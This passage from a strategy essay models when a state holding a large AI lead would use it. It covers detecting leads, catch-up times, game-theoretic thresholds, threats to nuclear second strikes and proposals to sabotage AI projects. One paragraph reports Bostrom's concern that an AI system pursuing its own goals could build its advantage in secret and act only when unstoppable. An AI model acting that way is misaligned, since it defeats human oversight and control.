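A rival may also learn about the lead even if its holder never uses it. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies takes only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that one state will find another's progress harder to observe than they acknowledge. Each may be right about a different part of the lead, because a satellite can show the size of a building and its power supply but not what the model inside can do. A rival might therefore know where the leading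 model was and still badly misjudge the size of the lead. Only well-placed spies or use of the lead would correct that mistake.

### When separate surprises point to one source

A single surprise rarely shows what produced it, but several might. Suppose a government usually meets one serious technical surprise a year, counting every field from software to sensors, and thinks that a rival with a large AI lead would cause six. It begins with a 2 per cent probability that its rival has such a lead. (These numbers are invented.) If surprises arrive independently at a steady rate, the usual formula for counting rare events, the Poisson distribution, gives this likelihood ratio for a year with *k* surprises:

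*likelihood ratio = 6^k × e^(−5)*

| Surprises in the year | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a large AI lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3% |
| 4 | 8.7 | 15% |
| 5 | 52 | 52% |
| 6 | 314 | 87% |

Two surprises lower the government's suspicion, because a rival with such a lead should have produced more. A holder that stopped at three surprises a year would arouse little suspicion but would use only half of its AI's capability. The victim also counts only the surprises it notices. It would have missed fast16 and noticed Stuxnet at least a year late.

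The calculation is more reliable in peacetime than in war. If states save their secret weapons for high stakes, as Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts, a war will bring many surprises at once even when no AI is involved. A government that faces six such surprises in the first month of a war should not conclude that one AI system produced them all.

Other signs would separate the two explanations better. Human laboratories tend to specialise, so breakthroughs in largely unrelated fields would suggest a more general source, although a large state has many laboratories. How quickly the attacker replaces blocked attacks would be even more informative. An agency with a stockpile of software flaws can respond to a repair with another attack the next day, but its stockpile will eventually run out. If a new attack follows every repair within days, month after month, and the later attacks get around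 defences that did not exist when the campaign began, the attacker must be inventing new attacks during the campaign.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The holder's decision depends heavily on how long the lead would last unused. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to fourteen months.

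These estimates compare only public models, leaving out any that a company or government keeps secret, so the true gap could be wider or narrower. They also measure performance on tests rather than usefulness in war. They support two different values of *P*, the chance that an unused capability still works next period. Rivals would on average match a particular model within seven months, which makes *P* low for anything that depends on that model. But the American lead had lasted for about three years because the leaders kept improving, which suggests a much higher *P* for the lead as a whole.

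The gap could also matter more if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. They write that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of development into one year. At that pace, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of progress at the old rate, provided the rival had not sped up too. Nobody has shown that research would accelerate this much, and the need for experiments and computing power might slow it.

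Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects a much slower change. He thinks AI will improve in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so neither the United States nor China will ever be far ahead in everything. Testing new discoveries and manufacturing new goods can take years. Mitre adds that in past military innovations, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) treats the question as open and offers a framework for telling temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones.

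### The holder's choice in the basic model

Axelrod and Iliev's model can show how these possibilities affect timing. In this example, the capability is the whole lead, a die roll sets the stakes each year, and the discount factor *w* stays at 0.9. The values of *P* and *S* below are illustrative because nobody has measured them for an AI lead.

Suppose the lead is long (*P* is 0.9) but open use would almost certainly end it (*S*, its chance of surviving use, is 0.05). The holder should then wait for fairly high stakes. The best threshold is 4, which makes the lead worth 4.37, compared with 4.29 for a threshold of 3 and 4.12 for 5. If the lead is short (*P* is 0.5) and *S* is still 0.05, the best threshold falls to 2, because the lead will probably disappear soon anyway.

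Covert use changes the answer more. Suppose the lead is short but using it adds only a one in ten chance of losing it, so that *S* is 0.45. The best threshold is then 1, so the holder should use the lead at every opportunity. The lead is worth 5.88, compared with 3.76 if used openly. A holder who can disguise the source therefore has good reason to use the lead constantly in small ways, well before any crisis.

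An *S* of 0.05 rests on the assumption that rivals can end the lead within a year of seeing it. They may take longer, as they did with the atomic bomb. The world learned of the American bomb in August 1945, but the Soviet Union, even with the help of spies, did not test its own until August 1949. If rivals could do as little about an AI lead, *S* would be almost as high as *P*, and exposure would give the holder hardly any reason to wait.

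### Adding retaliation and decisive use

The basic model leaves out the possibilities that the victim may retaliate and that the use may be decisive, meaning that it ends the contest. Both matter for a lead this large. The formula below is a new extension of Axelrod and Iliev's model that adds them. Axelrod and Iliev did not propose it, and its inputs are also invented.

Let *d* be the chance that open use is decisive, *W* the value of that outcome next period, and *R* the cost of retaliation next period if the use is not decisive. When the holder acts, it gains the stakes. With probability *d* it also gains *W*, and with probability 1 − *d* it pays *R* and keeps a working lead with probability *S*. That gives:

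*V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wdW − w(1 − d)R] / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − (1 − d)S)]*

For the long lead, with *R* at 5 and *d* at 0, the best threshold rises from 4 to 6, so the holder acts only on the highest roll, and the lead is worth just 0.79. If the use has a 30 per cent chance of being decisive and *W* is 20, the threshold drops to 3, lower than it was without retaliation, and the value rises to 6.35. The table shows the steps between these cases and repeats them for a short lead.

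| Chance that open use is decisive | Best threshold, long lead (P = 0.9) | Best threshold, short lead (P = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5 | 3 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 30% | 3 | 1 |

With these inputs, a holder with a short lead and a 30 per cent chance of a decisive blow should strike whatever the stakes, although the blow will probably fail. This result depends on the harm from retaliation, *R*, being smaller than the highest stakes on the die. Against a rival with nuclear weapons, *R* might be hundreds of times larger. If *R* is 1,000 and *W* is still 20, the holder loses by attacking, even on a roll of 6, unless *d* is above about 97 per cent. Much of the argument over AI and strategy is about whether anyone could have such a high chance of success and know that they had it.

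### Whether a first blow could be decisive

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He thought the chance of anyone gaining one would depend largely on how fast AI improved after reaching roughly human level. If the leader went far beyond that level in days or weeks, a rival a few months behind would not have a comparable system in time. If the change took decades, several projects would probably advance together.

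Bostrom also doubted that a human government would always use such an advantage. The United States did not try to conquer the world while it alone had the atomic bomb, and leaders tend to avoid enormous gambles when they are unsure of the result. He worried more about an AI system pursuing its own goals, which might gain most of its advantage in secret and act openly only when nobody could stop it.

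Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive blow by a state. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that nuclear deterrence limits what even a far more advanced state can demand. A country has a secure second strike if it can still launch a devastating reply after absorbing an attack. An attacker could try to remove that ability by destroying every weapon, cutting the links between leaders and their forces, or shooting down the missiles that remained.

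AI might help with all three. It could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic detectors to find submarines, and pick out mobile launchers from more images than human analysts can study. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoy launchers, driving the real ones faster, and playing recordings of submarines under water. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground and are hard to destroy even once found. Britain's submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders to retaliate even if the government is gone.

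The attacker also has to succeed everywhere at once. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 110 is:

*0.99^110 ≈ 0.33*

To have a 90 per cent chance of success overall, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance against each target. One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, who also notes that nobody can rehearse such an attack. Testing a program on the rival's real command network might look like the start of a war, and a simulated network is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the original. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Some presidents might trust a system that had been right about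 everything else, but it would still have no record on this task.

The two accept that a sudden leap in AI could change their argument, which relies on defenders having time to respond. They also think a temporary window of advantage is possible, as when the US Navy could follow most Soviet missile submarines. Even then, they think, the navy was never close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, also consider whether AGI might mainly put destructive weapons within more people's reach and leave the nuclear balance much as it is.

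In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent by making military equipment cheap. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, paperwork and systems work in aerospace, cutting equipment costs by a factor of ten. The leading country could then afford huge fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A poorer rival's new missiles would cost more to build than the leading country's defences against them.

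His own figures make this look harder than he suggests. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. He shows the advantage reversing when the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would only make the two cost the same, before the attacker added decoys. Making and operating rockets accounts for between 31 and 51 per cent of spending at the two American launch companies he examines. If AI removed every other cost, the total would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to remove about 70 to 80 per cent of the production and operating costs. Those costs include engineers' work and overpriced components, so large savings are possible, but he does not show that they would be that large.

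Pimpale's route would also expose the holder's intentions years before a strike. Rivals can watch satellites and interceptors go into orbit, even if they don't know that AI has made them affordable. He expects such projects to alarm other powers long before completion, leading them to build more missiles, allow themselves less time to decide whether to launch, and attack the leader's AI industry. A decisive cyberattack might be easier to conceal, but it is also the kind of attack the holder can test least. A large AI lead would therefore tend to give its holder either secrecy or confidence that an attack would be decisive, but rarely both.

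### Sabotage before first use

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to building a superintelligence, rather than wait to see whether an attack is decisive. They reason that the first state to build one might dominate the others, and that losing control of it might destroy them too. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

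In their account, a rival would begin with spying and go on to covert sabotage, such as extorting insiders into altering a model or making its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Burying the data centre would offer limited protection, because insiders could still damage it, and construction would take three to five times as long. They compare the situation to the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The comparison supports only part of their case, since the United States did not attack and China tested a bomb in 1964.

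In the extended model, a threat of sabotage lowers *P*. If this turns a long lead into a short one, the best threshold falls in every row of the table. A threat meant to restrain the leader could therefore make it act sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they want rivals to intervene before the system is finished, when the leader has nothing to use. But the rival would have to know when a project is close to success, and misjudging this in either direction could be disastrous.

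Mazarr summarises an earlier essay in which he and two RAND colleagues raised this problem. They saw no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to attack, and doubted that intelligence would be good enough to justify starting a war. They also thought a threat to attack was not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A leader who did believe the threat might race to finish first. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other so anxiously that it was likely to misread what it saw.

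The point about hundreds of sites applies mainly to bombing, since covert sabotage needs access to only a few important computers or people. But Hendrycks and colleagues offer Stuxnet as a precedent for such sabotage, and the inspectors' figures suggest that Stuxnet had only a modest effect on Iran's output. Sabotage also cannot deter anyone if it stays hidden.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they believed a rival's project endangered their survival. They added that the right measures could make the situation more stable. The original paper had proposed some such measures, including inspections, remote sites for data centres, and a clear understanding of which acts would provoke which response. Inspections would help with the problem of timing, but would also show rivals how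 large the lead was.

RAND researchers have since proposed making a sudden attack less useful. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each disperses and protects its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. In the extended model, such measures reduce *d*. Cutting *d* from 30 to 10 per cent would raise the best threshold from 3 to 5 for a long lead and from 1 to 3 for a short one. Unlike sabotage, these measures do not depend on correctly judging a rival's progress.

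Leaders' beliefs about *d* may affect their decisions as much as its true value. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a newly developed AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. People may be bolder in exercises, where nobody will act on their advice. Mazarr reports that, for now, most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.
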